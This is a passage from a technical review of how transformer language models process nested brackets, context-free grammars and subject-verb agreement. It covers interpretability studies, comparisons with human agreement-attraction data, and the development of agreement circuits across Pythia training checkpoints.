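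The result for soft attention limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy, because the correct bracket might still be slightly more probable than the others. Hahn notes that proving limits for soft attention as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in computational complexity. Neither proof implies that a transformer must fail on a 20-word sentence.

### Matching brackets in two layers

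Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, showed that transformers can process nested brackets if the nesting depth is limited. This limit rules out strings like the one in the hard-attention proof, in which a fifth of all symbols are consecutive opening brackets. Their soft-attention construction relies on layer normalisation, which rescales vectors and can make a small difference large again.

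The first layer computes the depth. One head gives equal weight to all positions so far and copies +1 from each opening bracket and −1 from each closing one. After "( [ ( )", the average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 2/4, which is the depth divided by the number of symbols. The feed-forward network then turns this fraction into a vector **v** of length 1 whose direction depends only on the depth. The vectors at two positions have a dot product of 1 if the depths are equal and less than 1 otherwise.

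The second layer finds the bracket to close. At position *i*, a head gives each position *j* up to *i* the score

20*m*² (**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ) + *j*/*n* + 2*o*ⱼ,

where *n* is the length of the string and *o*ⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The first term favours the same depth, the second favours later positions, and the third favours opening brackets. For the last position of "( [", with *m* = 3 and *n* = 6, the scores are:

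| Position | Bracket | Depth | Same depth | Later position | Opening bracket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 169.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 171.7 |
| 2 | [ | 2 | 180.0 | 0.3 | 2 | 182.3 |
| 3 | ( | 3 | 166.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 168.7 |
| 4 | ) | 2 | 180.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 180.7 |

The head copies from the highest-scoring position, the square bracket, so the model can predict "]". This works because the latest opening bracket at the current depth is always the one to close. If the depth had dropped below 2 after that bracket, a later opening bracket would have raised it to 2 again and would now score higher.

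A transformer needs memory proportional to log *k* for each token, whereas a recurrent network needs memory proportional to *m* log *k*. However, a transformer keeps a vector for every earlier token, so its total memory grows with the length of the text. Its activations also need about log₂ *n* bits of precision to distinguish *n* positions.

Yao and colleagues also give a construction with *m* + 1 layers, in which each layer matches the innermost remaining pairs and removes them from consideration. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) illustrates a version for depth 2 with "(())(()())". One step marks the adjacent pairs, which leaves "()()", and the next step marks the rest. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) uses this version as a test case for formal verification.

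The inside-out procedure completes small groups before larger ones, much like a bottom-up parser. The two-layer procedure needs only a count and a lookup, without building groups. Since both handle nesting correctly, perfect accuracy on nested strings doesn't show that a model computes in the order of a tree.

### Attention patterns that reveal little

Trained transformers can learn these languages too. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, two-layer transformers predicted closing brackets with over 99.9% accuracy for up to 128 bracket types and a depth of 15. Accuracy stayed above 94% on strings longer than those in training, but this required encoding each position *j* as a single number proportional to *j*. Models using either of two standard position encodings failed to generalise to longer strings in tests on Dyck-(8, 10).

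These scores don't show which algorithm the models learned. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a two-layer transformer can generate a Dyck language even if its attention is completely uniform. The essential requirement is that the contributions of two matching brackets cancel out. Suppose that the three opening brackets in "( [" contribute the vectors **a**, **b** and **c**, and the closing bracket contributes −**c**. The sum is

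**a** + **b** + **c** − **c** = **a** + **b**.

The sum is a record of the stack. If each combination of bracket type and depth has its own vector, the feed-forward layer can determine from the sum that the deepest open bracket is "[". A researcher who looked only at the attention weights would see nothing resembling bracket matching.

Wen and colleagues trained models on brackets of two types with a depth of 4. All the models were at least 97% accurate, but their attention patterns varied. The researchers compared 40 training runs by adding up the squared differences between attention weights on one string. The average difference between two runs was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they restricted the first layer to output only each bracket's type and depth, the average dropped to 0.24. Most patterns did not point to the bracket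 that had to be closed.

The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. Models in which matching brackets cancelled less completely tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues improved accuracy on long strings by penalising changes in a model's predictions when a balanced string was added at the beginning.

Wen and colleagues also proved that inspecting a single weight matrix can fail to reveal which function a transformer computes. Setting some of a large random transformer's weights to zero is enough to approximate any given smaller transformer. Two models that compute different functions can therefore come from the same random transformer and share an identical matrix. These results concern methods that look at one component in isolation, and Wen and colleagues say the results don't contradict work on whole circuits.

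### Interventions on trained models

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* used interventions to identify the mechanism in trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer. The training sequences had 20 to 40 bracket types and nesting depths of 10 to 18. In the first layer, attention was spread over many positions. In the second, the 64-dimensional base model placed about 98% or more of its attention on the bracket that had to be closed. This pattern resembles the two-layer construction.

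On the harder languages, blocking that one link lowered accuracy by about 97 percentage points for brackets at least ten positions apart, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points. Activation patching at the closing bracket produced no recovery before the second layer's attention and full recovery after it.

A probe could also predict depth from these models, with a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth in the harder languages. Yet removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not lower accuracy. Removing a few directions for tree distance also had almost no effect, whereas removing the same number of random directions hurt performance considerably. However, changing the same information in the queries and keys affected where the second layer attended. The models may therefore use depth to find the correct bracket but not afterwards, much as BERT stops using the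 number encoded at the subject.

It is unclear why these models attended so consistently to the right bracket when those of Wen and colleagues did not. One possible reason is that these models had too few dimensions to store the stack as a sum with a separate dimension for each bracket type and depth. That takes 20 × 10 = 200 dimensions in Dyck-(20, 10), and these models had at most 64. In the smaller language it takes 2 × 4 = 8, and Wen and colleagues' models had 50. However, more compact codes exist, and the studies also differ in their training and position encodings.

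For very simple languages, researchers can now translate a trained model into a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) does this with RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The paper reduces a one-layer model that handles one type of bracket, nested to depth 2, to a short program with 100% accuracy on the task. With only one bracket type, a model just has to track the depth, so the example doesn't test how models remember different types.

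### Grammars that require dynamic programming

Brackets are easy to parse because each symbol shows whether it opens or closes a group. Other grammars are ambiguous until more of the string is available. In a made-up grammar with the rules A → B C, B → 1 or 1 2, and C → 3 or 2 3, the 2 in "1 2 3" can belong to either B or C.

Dynamic programming handles such cases by recording every possible phrase once and reusing it. Let DP(*i*, *j*, *a*) be true if symbol *a* can produce the part of the string after position *i* and up to position *j*. For a rule *a* → *b c*,

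DP(*i*, *j*, *a*) is true if DP(*i*, *h*, *b*) and DP(*h*, *j*, *c*) are true for some *h* between *i* and *j*.

In the example, DP(0, 1, B) and DP(1, 3, C) are both true, so DP(0, 3, A) is true. DP(0, 2, B) and DP(2, 3, C) give the same result.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers on artificial grammars that are hard to parse in this way. Their main grammars have seven levels, with three symbols at each level below the root. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level, and the resulting strings are typically 200 to 350 symbols long. The models have 12 layers, like GPT-2 Small, and were trained on about 4.9 billion symbols without any information about the parse trees.

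The models learned to complete strings correctly most of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to predict, for every symbol, which phrase contains it at each level of the tree. The table shows the results for the hardest grammar. Its error column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-symbol probabilities are from the true ones (0 means they match exactly). The other columns give the probes' accuracy in percent.

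| Model | Error | Smallest phrases | Middle level | Largest phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 design | 0.00455 | 100 | 94.3 | 85.9 |
| With relative positions | 0.00043 | 100 | 94.8 | 93.5 |
| Attention depends only on position | 0.00093 | 100 | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| Fixed, uniform attention | 0.00112 | 100 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa, a BERT-type model | – | 100 | 96.3 | 77.5 |
| Untrained model | – | 71.3 | 44.6 | 68.6 |

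The trained models do much better than the untrained one, so the probes aren't simply doing the parsing themselves. A probe can identify a phrase from just the vectors at the phrase's last position and its immediate neighbours. DeBERTa's lower score on the largest phrases may come from its training task, since nearby symbols are often enough to predict a hidden one.

The attention weights also reflect the grammar. For each head, Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average weight at each distance to remove any general preference for nearby or distant symbols. The remaining weight was highest between the ends of adjacent phrases. Dynamic programming requires similar links, because to combine a phrase that ends at *h* with one that ends at *j*, a model at position *j* has to retrieve what it stored at *h*.

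Allen-Zhu and Li call this strong evidence that the models largely imitate dynamic programming, although they can't say which version. Their table is a reason for caution, because phrases can be read from the models with fixed, uniform attention as well as from the models with relative positions. A model can therefore encode the tree without directing attention to phrase boundaries, although models with more flexible attention predict more accurately.

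The probes also test only phrases that belong to the correct tree. Dynamic programming would also record possible phrases that turn out to be wrong, such as one of the two readings of B in "1 2 3" when later symbols rule it out. Finding such phrases in the model would be better evidence that it uses dynamic programming. To test whether the model uses what the probes find, researchers could replace a stored phrase at one boundary and check whether the prediction at the next boundary changes.

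*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) studies how networks learn such grammars. It uses a related family of random grammars, which mix two-symbol and three-symbol rules, as a simplified model of language.

### From artificial languages to English

In English, people seldom nest clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep, so a model that tracked only whether each open subject is singular or plural would rarely need more than the 15 stacks counted above. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar derived from a corpus of parsed English sentences averaging 28 tokens. They considered this grammar too easy for studying how models parse, because the parts of speech usually show how words group together. A model that uses dynamic programming on their artificial grammars may therefore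 not need it for English.

English is also harder than brackets because not every noun needs a verb, whereas every opening bracket needs a closing one. A model has to work out which nouns need verbs before it can use anything like a stack. Adding "near the cabinets" to a nested clause pushes GPT-2 below chance on the inner verb, which would not happen if GPT-2 reliably identified those nouns and then matched depths.

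In natural language, word meanings offer clues that brackets don't, such as which nouns suit a verb. Artificial grammars lack these meanings but can include word categories. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each basic symbol with a word drawn from a set, much as a noun slot can hold many different nouns, the models gave words from the same set similar embeddings. Real text also contains mistakes. Models trained only on correct strings correctly completed about 30% of openings that contained errors, while models also trained on strings with errors correctly completed 60 to 82%, depending on the type of error.

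A design that suits brackets may not suit English. When Yao and colleagues trained BERT-type models on Wikipedia text, the position encoding that had worked best on long bracket strings gave a higher loss than a learned encoding (1.55 against 1.31).

The retrieval step is the best candidate for a mechanism that transfers between bracket matching and agreement. In small transformers trained on artificial agreement sentences, one attention link to the subject does much the same job as the link to an open bracket, and in Pythia-1b, one head carries most of the number signal to the verb. But Pythia-1b has not learned to match brackets reliably. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that, with four bracket types, it chooses the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although its training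 data included source code. Strings of bare brackets are unlike most of that data, so the score may understate how well the model handles nesting in code or prose. Still, the model strongly favours the right verb in agreement tests, so it can do well on agreement without a reliable general procedure for matching brackets.

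## Agreement errors in models and in human readers

People sometimes say "The key to the cabinets are rusty", and they often miss the mistake when they read it. Psycholinguists call this agreement attraction. Models also make more errors when an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject, comes between the subject and the verb, so some researchers use models to study how people process sentences. But a model and a person could make the same error for different reasons.

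### Attraction in speech and reading

Bock and Miller published the first systematic study in 1991. As Linzen and Leonard describe it, participants heard an opening such as "the key to the cabinets", repeated it and completed the sentence however they liked. They made many more agreement errors when the opening contained an attractor.

In 2009, Wagers, Lau and Phillips studied reading instead. Their participants pressed a key to reveal each word, and the time between presses showed where they had difficulty. von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, use two of these experiments, with 46 and 60 readers, as their human benchmark. The main findings were:

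- Readers slow down at a verb of the wrong number, but an attractor reduces the delay. They read "were" faster after "The key to the cabinets" than after "The key to the cabinet".
- In grammatical sentences, an attractor makes no reliable difference. Readers take about as long over "was" after either opening. Wagers and colleagues call this the grammaticality asymmetry.
- The effect appears with singular subjects but not reliably with plural ones.
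- The attractor can be outside the verb's clause, as in "The musicians who the reviewer praise so highly will probably win a Grammy".

### A faulty subject or a faulty search

One explanation for agreement errors is that people store the wrong number for the subject. In Eberhard, Cutting and Bock's 2005 marking and morphing model, the whole subject phrase has a graded number value. This value combines the number of things the speaker has in mind with the grammatical number of the words in the phrase, so "cabinets" can make "the key to the cabinets" partly plural.

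The other explanation, cue-based retrieval, is that people store the subject correctly but sometimes retrieve the wrong noun. A verb provides cues, such as "subject" and "plural" for "are", and the reader searches memory for a noun that matches them. "Cabinets" matches the plural cue, though it isn't the subject, so the reader may retrieve it by mistake and overlook the error. In one version of this account, readers predict the verb's number from the subject and search memory only if the verb doesn't match the prediction.

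The accounts differ on grammatical sentences. Suppose that noticing a mismatch costs a reader 100 milliseconds. Suppose also that readers either store "the key to the cabinets" as plural 20% of the time, or retrieve "cabinets" in 20% of their searches. The average delays at the verb would be:

| Sentence | Faulty storage | Faulty retrieval after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet *is* | 0 ms | 0 ms |
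| The key to the cabinets *is* | 20 ms | 0 ms |
| The key to the cabinet *are* | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| The key to the cabinets *are* | 80 ms | 80 ms |

If readers wrongly stored a singular subject as plural, they should slow down at "is" as often as they overlook the error in "are". Wagers and colleagues found no such slowdown at grammatical verbs and concluded that attraction in reading comes from retrieval. The sentence about the musicians supports this conclusion, because "musicians" isn't part of the subject "the reviewer" and has no obvious way to change the subject's number.

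The evidence isn't conclusive. Von der Malsburg and Padó caution that some reported null effects may be real but small. Hammerly, Staub and Dillon (2019) argue that the asymmetry reflects response bias, a general preference for one answer when people judge sentences, although this doesn't directly explain reading times. Yadav and colleagues (2023) combine two accounts by modeling reading with both distorted number features and cue-based retrieval.

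### Similar error rates, different patterns

Linzen and Leonard compared people with LSTMs they had trained explicitly to predict a verb's number. They showed 384 people sentence openings such as "The demo tape from the popular rock singers" and "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers", then asked them to choose "is" or "are". With a singular subject and a plural noun in a relative clause, people chose the wrong verb 22.6% of the time. The LSTMs' highest error rates were similar, at 30% for the small networks and 24% for the large ones. Both people and LSTMs made more errors with singular subjects than with plural ones.

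The LSTMs made far more errors when the attractor was in a relative clause than in a prepositional phrase, but people made slightly more when it was in a prepositional phrase (*p* = 0.02 for singular subjects with a plural attractor).

A second experiment used sentences with two nouns after the subject, such as "The bird that ate the worms near the trees". The number of "worms" affected people's error rate, but a plural "trees" had no significant effect. For the LSTMs, two plural nouns caused more errors than one. Linzen and Leonard then reversed the order, as in "The bird near the trees that eats the worms". The LSTMs' error rate more than doubled, and "trees" still had little effect, although it was now closer to the subject. In the original order, "worms" was both the noun closest to the subject and the one directly inside the relative clause, so people and LSTMs made similar errors for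 different reasons.

Arehalli and Linzen (2020), in *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All, Agreement Attraction Effects*, ran a broader comparison with five LSTMs trained on word prediction, using the same design as Gulordava's. For experiments in which people completed sentences, they calculated the LSTMs' error rate as

P(wrong form of "be") / [P(is) + P(are)].

This keeps more information than counting only which form is more probable. The table lists the six human findings they tested.

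| Human finding | Example | Found in LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors have more effect in a prepositional phrase than in a relative clause | The demo tape *from* / *that promoted* the rock singers | Yes |
| Of two nested nouns, the one higher in the tree has more effect | The threat to the *presidents* of the company | No, the later noun had more effect |
| In a phrase with "or", the later noun has more effect | if the boy or the *girls* | Yes |
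| People use more plural verbs when they picture separate individuals | The gang *on* / *near* the motorcycles | No |
| Attractors have more effect after a preposition than as a direct object | The waitress who sat *near the girls* / *sat the girls* | No |
| Attractors outside the clause have an effect, mainly in ungrammatical sentences | The *musicians* who the reviewer praise | Yes, but with some effect in grammatical sentences too |

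The first row contradicts the earlier result for LSTMs. Arehalli and Linzen suggest that predicting every word teaches a network more about syntax than predicting only the number of one verb. The second row fits what is known about the mechanism, since an LSTM of this design has short-range units that track the most recent noun. People's errors depend more on the noun's place in the syntax tree, a pattern those units would not produce.

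### Why surprisal shows the asymmetry

Researchers usually compare models with human readers by calculating each word's surprisal, or negative log-probability, which in general predicts reading times fairly well. In *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, Ryu and Lewis (2021) showed that GPT-2's surprisal also predicts attraction. In ungrammatical sentences, the verb has lower surprisal when the attractor matches it in number, and people also read it faster.

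Arehalli and Linzen found that their LSTMs also reproduced the grammaticality asymmetry. This puzzled them, because LSTMs seem to store the subject's number, and an error in that number should affect grammatical and ungrammatical verbs equally.

The logarithm in surprisal probably explains much of the asymmetry. If an attractor raises P(are) from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers P(is) from 0.30 to 0.28, both probabilities change by 0.02, but the surprisal of "are" falls by 1.6 bits while that of "is" rises by only 0.1 bits. A model that stored the subject's number incorrectly and retrieved nothing would therefore still show the asymmetry.

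The figures from von der Malsburg and Padó fit this explanation. They tested eleven transformers with 120 million to 4 billion parameters on sentences such as "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed". The attractor lowered the average surprisal of the ungrammatical verb from 12.7 to 10.4 bits, raising its probability from about 0.00015 to 0.00076. If all of that added probability came from the grammatical verb, which had a probability of about 0.022, the grammatical verb's surprisal would rise by only 0.04 bits. Von der Malsburg and Padó found no significant effect of the attractor in grammatical sentences across the eleven models.

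This also weakens the argument from human reading times. The 20 ms slowdown in the worked example depends on the assumption that a reader either notices a mismatch or doesn't. If reading time depends on the logarithm of a word's probability, as surprisal theory holds, then a faulty stored number could make "are" much easier to read but slow readers at "is" by too little to measure.

### Transformers and relative clauses

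In sentences with prepositional phrases, all eleven transformers showed attraction when the subject was singular and the verb was ungrammatical. Nine also showed a smaller attraction effect with plural subjects, which Wagers and colleagues did not find in readers. This difference may not be a failure of the models, because Linzen and Leonard's participants also made attraction errors with plural subjects, although less often.

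The models did much worse on relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer want to promote". People show the same pattern with these clauses as with prepositional phrases, but none of the models reproduced it, and the three XGLM models didn't even show the basic attraction effect. Ten of the eleven models also gave "want" lower surprisal in "The marine who the officers want to promote" than in "The marines who the officers want to promote". Both sentences are grammatical, and neither account of attraction predicts that a mismatching noun would lower the verb's surprisal.

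Von der Malsburg and Padó conclude that current transformers don't explain how people process agreement, but part of this result may have little to do with agreement. With plural subjects, changing "marines" to "marine" lowered surprisal by about 0.8 bits whether the verb was "want" or "wants". The change therefore hardly affected the models' preference between the two forms, and may only have made the verb itself more likely. This problem affects verbs like "want" more than "was" and "were", which the other experiment used, because surprisal also depends on how likely the verb itself is.

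Transformers might instead have learned attraction errors from text that people wrote. They would then reproduce the human pattern without sharing its cause. Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest searching the training data for such errors.

### Attention as memory retrieval

Ryu and Lewis also proposed a closer connection between transformers and human memory. An attention head's query resembles the cues at a verb, and the keys resemble the features of the words stored in memory. The attention weight shows how well each stored word matches the cues.

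In "The key to the cabinets are", the cues at the verb are "subject" and "plural". Each noun scores one point for every cue it matches, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights. "Key" matches "subject" and "cabinets" matches "plural", so both score 1 and the weight on "cabinets" is e¹/(e¹ + e¹) = 0.50. If "cabinets" were replaced with "cabinet", that noun would score 0 and its weight would be e⁰/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.27. For the verb "is", the cues are "subject" and "singular".

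| Verb | Other noun | Score of "key" | Score of other noun | Weight on other noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| are | cabinets | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| are | cabinet | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| is | cabinets | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| is | cabinet | 2 | 1 | 0.27 |

If the weight is the chance of retrieving a noun, a reader would overlook the error in "The key to the cabinets are" half the time and wrongly see an error in "The key to the cabinets is" 12% of the time. Doubling every score leaves the 50% unchanged and reduces the 12% to 2%. Cue-based retrieval can therefore produce a strong asymmetry even if the reader searches memory at every verb.

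Unlike in this example, a real attention head returns a weighted mixture of values rather than one retrieved word. GPT-2 Small also has 144 heads, whereas theories of human memory usually allow only one or two retrievals per word.

GPT-2 calculates the probability of "are" when it processes "cabinets", before it reads the verb. Attention from "are" can affect only the predictions of later words. A verb's surprisal and the attention from that verb therefore measure different steps, so a match between them doesn't show that one causes the other.

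### Attention weights and human data

Ryu and Lewis measured how widely a head spreads its attention with entropy,

*H* = −Σⱼ *a*ⱼ log₂ *a*ⱼ,

where *a*ⱼ is the weight on word *j*. In the example with "are", entropy is 1 bit with "cabinets" and 0.84 bits with "cabinet", so the attractor creates more competition. However, entropy doesn't show which noun is winning. Weights of 0.73 and 0.27 give the same value whichever noun has the larger weight.

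Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, built a recurrent network with a single attention head, so that it performs one retrieval per word. They left out the memory cells used in LSTMs to make the network rely on attention for distant words. They trained 15 networks on about 103 million words of Wikipedia, and 10 also learned to predict each word's syntactic category.

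The test sentences came from a study in which people memorised a verb, read an opening and judged whether the verb was a plausible continuation. Some verbs had the wrong number, as in "The drawer with the handles really *open*". Others didn't suit the subject's meaning, as in "The drawer with the knife really *cuts*". The researchers predicted how often people would reject the verb from the network's relative attention:

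relative attention = weight on subject / (weight on subject + weight on other noun).

When the other noun matched the verb in number or meaning, relative attention fell and people rejected the verb less often. When a sentence had both kinds of violation, the two effects added up in both the network and people. But even without a matching noun, relative attention was only 0.53 to 0.56, while people rejected 75 to 90% of the verbs. The network also showed a larger effect for number than for meaning, while people showed no difference.

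This test used only ungrammatical sentences. The results show that attention can resemble faulty retrieval, but they can't separate the two accounts, because that requires grammatical sentences.

In GPT-2, one of the syntax heads that Ryu and Lewis identified was sensitive only to matching number, and another only to matching meaning. It is unclear how to combine such heads into one measure of retrieval difficulty.

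### What the stored items are

Human memory might store whole phrases rather than separate words. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary transformer with a Transformer Grammar, a model that also builds a parse tree. When a phrase is complete, the Transformer Grammar replaces it with a single vector, and later words can attend to that vector but not to the individual words in the phrase.

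Yoshida and colleagues used attention entropy from both models to predict the reading times of 180 people on ten English stories. The table shows how much adding attention entropy improved a statistical model that already included surprisal, word length and word frequency.

| Source of attention entropy | Improvement in log-likelihood | Effect of a one-standard-deviation increase |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Grammar | 96.3 | 2.91 ms |
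| Ordinary transformer | 35.2 | 1.77 ms |

Each model also explained some variation that the other didn't, so Yoshida and colleagues suggest that people store both phrases and sequences of words. The Transformer Grammar had an advantage because the researchers gave it the correct tree for every sentence, but trees from a parser gave similar results. The effects are small compared with the average reading time of 335 ms, and the study did not test agreement errors.

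By the time a Transformer Grammar reaches the verb in "The key to the cabinets are", it has composed the subject into a single vector, so no attention head can retrieve "cabinets" separately. If the model still showed attraction, the subject's vector would have to contain the wrong number, as in marking and morphing. In "The musicians who the reviewer praise", "musicians" is outside the subject of "praise", so a head could still retrieve it by mistake. Attraction in the second sentence but not the first would suggest that retrieval causes the errors.

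### Ambiguous word forms in four languages

Cue-based retrieval also predicts that a noun will interfere more if its form could belong to a subject. In German, the plural article "die" can mark either a subject or an object, an overlap linguists call syncretism, while "den" can't mark a plural subject. German speakers make more agreement errors after "die Demonstrationen" than after "den Demonstrationen". Syncretism increases attraction in some languages but not in others, and nobody has a well-tested explanation for the difference.

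*Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (Turk and Neu, 2026) tests whether language models show the same differences. It uses a GPT-2-type model for each language to measure how much a plural attractor changes the surprisal of an ungrammatical plural verb. A more negative change means stronger attraction.

| Language | Syncretism increases human errors | Change with syncretic form (bits) | Change with distinct form (bits) |
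|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | −2.01 | −0.54 |
| German | Yes | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.54 | −0.04 |
| Turkish | No | −0.59 | −0.69 |

Turk and Neu count German as a successful replication in their abstract, but their table shows almost no effect of syncretism in German, and they write in their discussion that the model underestimates the effect. The Turkish result is weak evidence that the model matches human readers, because the standard errors (0.85 and 1.23 bits) are larger than the changes.

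The English comparison confounds case with position. In "The statue in the elves' gardens", the syncretic plural "gardens" comes right before the verb, while the distinct form "elves'" is farther away. Turk and Neu also measured the effect of "elves'" in phrases that already contained "gardens". A model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would show the same difference without using case.

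The most informative difference between the model and people is in Russian. The form "večerinki" can mean "of the party" or "parties", and Russian speakers make more errors after it when it means "of the party" than after the true plural "večerinok" ("of the parties"). The model showed almost no difference between the two. Turk and Neu suggest that the form of a word misleads people more easily, while the model relies more on the surrounding sentence.

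They also measured attention entropy in BERT-type models, where the effects were smaller and less certain. BERT is a poor stand-in for a human reader because its input also includes the words after the verb.

### Interventions that would separate the accounts

These comparisons with human data use error rates, surprisal or attention weights, and none of them changes a model component to test what causes attraction. Timkey and Linzen also trained versions of their network without attention, and these predicted words less well. This shows that attention helps word prediction in general, but not that it causes agreement errors.

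Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, intervened on the keys and values that the retrieval comparison relies on. They swapped one or the other between pairs of factual prompts in models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. When they swapped only the values, the models tended to give the other prompt's answer. This supports the idea that values carry the retrieved content, but the test involved facts rather than agreement.

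A similar swap could test agreement in Pythia-1b or Gemma 2B, since researchers have already found the main attention head that brings the subject's number to the last word in each of these models. Take the openings "The guard that the doctor liked" and "The guard that the doctors liked". If the second gives plural verbs higher odds, the model shows attraction. Researchers could then change what the head copies while it processes the second opening:

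- Replace only the value at "doctors" with the value at "doctor" from the first opening. If the attraction disappears, the head was copying number from the wrong noun, which is a retrieval error.
- Replace only the values at the other words. If the attraction disappears, the number of "doctors" had already altered what the model stored at those words, which is a storage error.

The altered words would have to come after "doctors", because the model reads from left to right. If neither swap changed the result, the attraction would have to affect the verb through parts of the model other than this head.

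This experiment examines the model before it reads the verb, so it can't test whether the verb's own number acts as a cue. The network with one attention head is better suited to testing this. After "The key to the cabinets are", researchers could remove the number direction from the query at "are". In the worked example, this would remove the cue "plural" and reduce the weight on "cabinets" from 0.50 to 0.27. If attraction came only from a faulty stored number, the weight should stay the same. Researchers would also need to check whether the network then treated "are" as more of an error, for example by measuring units that respond to agreement violations.

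## How agreement mechanisms form during training

The circuits described so far come from fully trained models. To study how these circuits develop, researchers use checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints over 143,000 training steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. The PolyPythias are versions of these models trained with other random seeds, which change the starting weights and data order. Comparing them helps researchers distinguish general patterns from accidents of a single run.

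### Common verb forms, then nearby nouns

Michaelov and Arnett tested ten runs of each Pythia size from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on agreement rose fairly smoothly, but accuracy for each combination of singular and plural nouns did not. The separate curves show three phases:

1. The models favour whichever form of a verb is more common in the training text. For "be" this is "is". For other verbs it is the plural, such as "know", which is also the bare form.
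2. From about step 128 to step 512, the choice between "is" and "are" starts to follow the preceding word. Accuracy rises sharply after "The athletes" and "The athletes near the bikes", but it falls after "The athlete near the bikes", where the models now favour "are".
3. Accuracy improves in all conditions.

Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the first two phases occur because transformers are known to match the frequencies of single words early in training, then those of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. This explanation fits the finding that the second phase comes later for verbs that the models split into two tokens, such as "admires". A model can match a one-token verb's number to the preceding noun using one token of context, but it needs two tokens of context for the second token of "admires".

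The order also fits what each rule requires of a transformer. Only agreement with a more distant subject needs an attention head to carry number, so it plausibly takes longest to learn.

### Agreement by step 2,000

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* follows ten runs of Pythia-410M and one of Pythia-1B through training. Yao and colleagues used 192 pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred the singular verb, so every model got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, they had learned agreement.

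| | Accuracy, step 2,000 | Accuracy, step 143,000 | Agreement gap, step 2,000 | Agreement gap, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M (median of ten runs) | 96.9% | 91.7% | 3.35 | 3.39 |
| Pythia-1B | 99.0% | 94.8% | 3.21 | 3.48 |

The agreement gap, the average log-odds of the right verb, grew slightly while accuracy fell. In Pythia-1B, accuracy fell by eight of the 192 pairs, and the errors at the end of training occur in sentences with an attractor. Yao and colleagues call the decline somewhat mysterious. Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that models learn attraction errors from human text. This would explain the decline, since a model that imitates text more closely might also reproduce more of its mistakes, but the checkpoints alone can't confirm it. Michaelov and Arnett used other sentences, scored each one separately, and report that accuracy keeps improving until the end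 of training.

### Fewer neurons at the subject

The circuit kept changing after the models had learned agreement. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues used relevance patching (RelP) to rank the MLP neurons at the subject. They then estimated how many of the top-ranked neurons it took to form a group at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for agreement. The table gives these numbers for Pythia-1B and some of the ten Pythia-410M runs, along with the median of all ten.

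| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, median | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| Seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Seed 2 | 345 | 153 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| Seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| Seed 3 (loss spike) | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Seed 4 (loss spike) | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

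The early decline is large in every run. Small differences in group size are less informative, because the researchers tested only groups whose sizes were powers of two and interpolated between them. In most runs, the later groups consist largely of neurons from the earlier ones. In Pythia-1B, all 21 neurons in the group at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final group. Training therefore seems to concentrate the signal in neurons that already carried it.

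Seeds 3 and 4 are exceptions. Both had loss spikes (sudden increases in prediction error), and the number of neurons jumped at the same points, around steps 83,000 and 123,000. Seed 3 continued to handle agreement well, although none of its 12 neurons from step 50,000 were in the final group of 30. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to handle agreement and relearned it. It ended with a group of 255 neurons that included only one of the earlier 35.

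Yao and colleagues infer a general pressure towards fewer neurons because seed 3 began to concentrate the signal again after its spike. But the neuron counts for seeds 2 and 9 also rose after step 50,000, and neither seed was an outlier in training. The evidence for a steady decline is therefore good for roughly the first third of training and weak after that.

### A new attention head takes over

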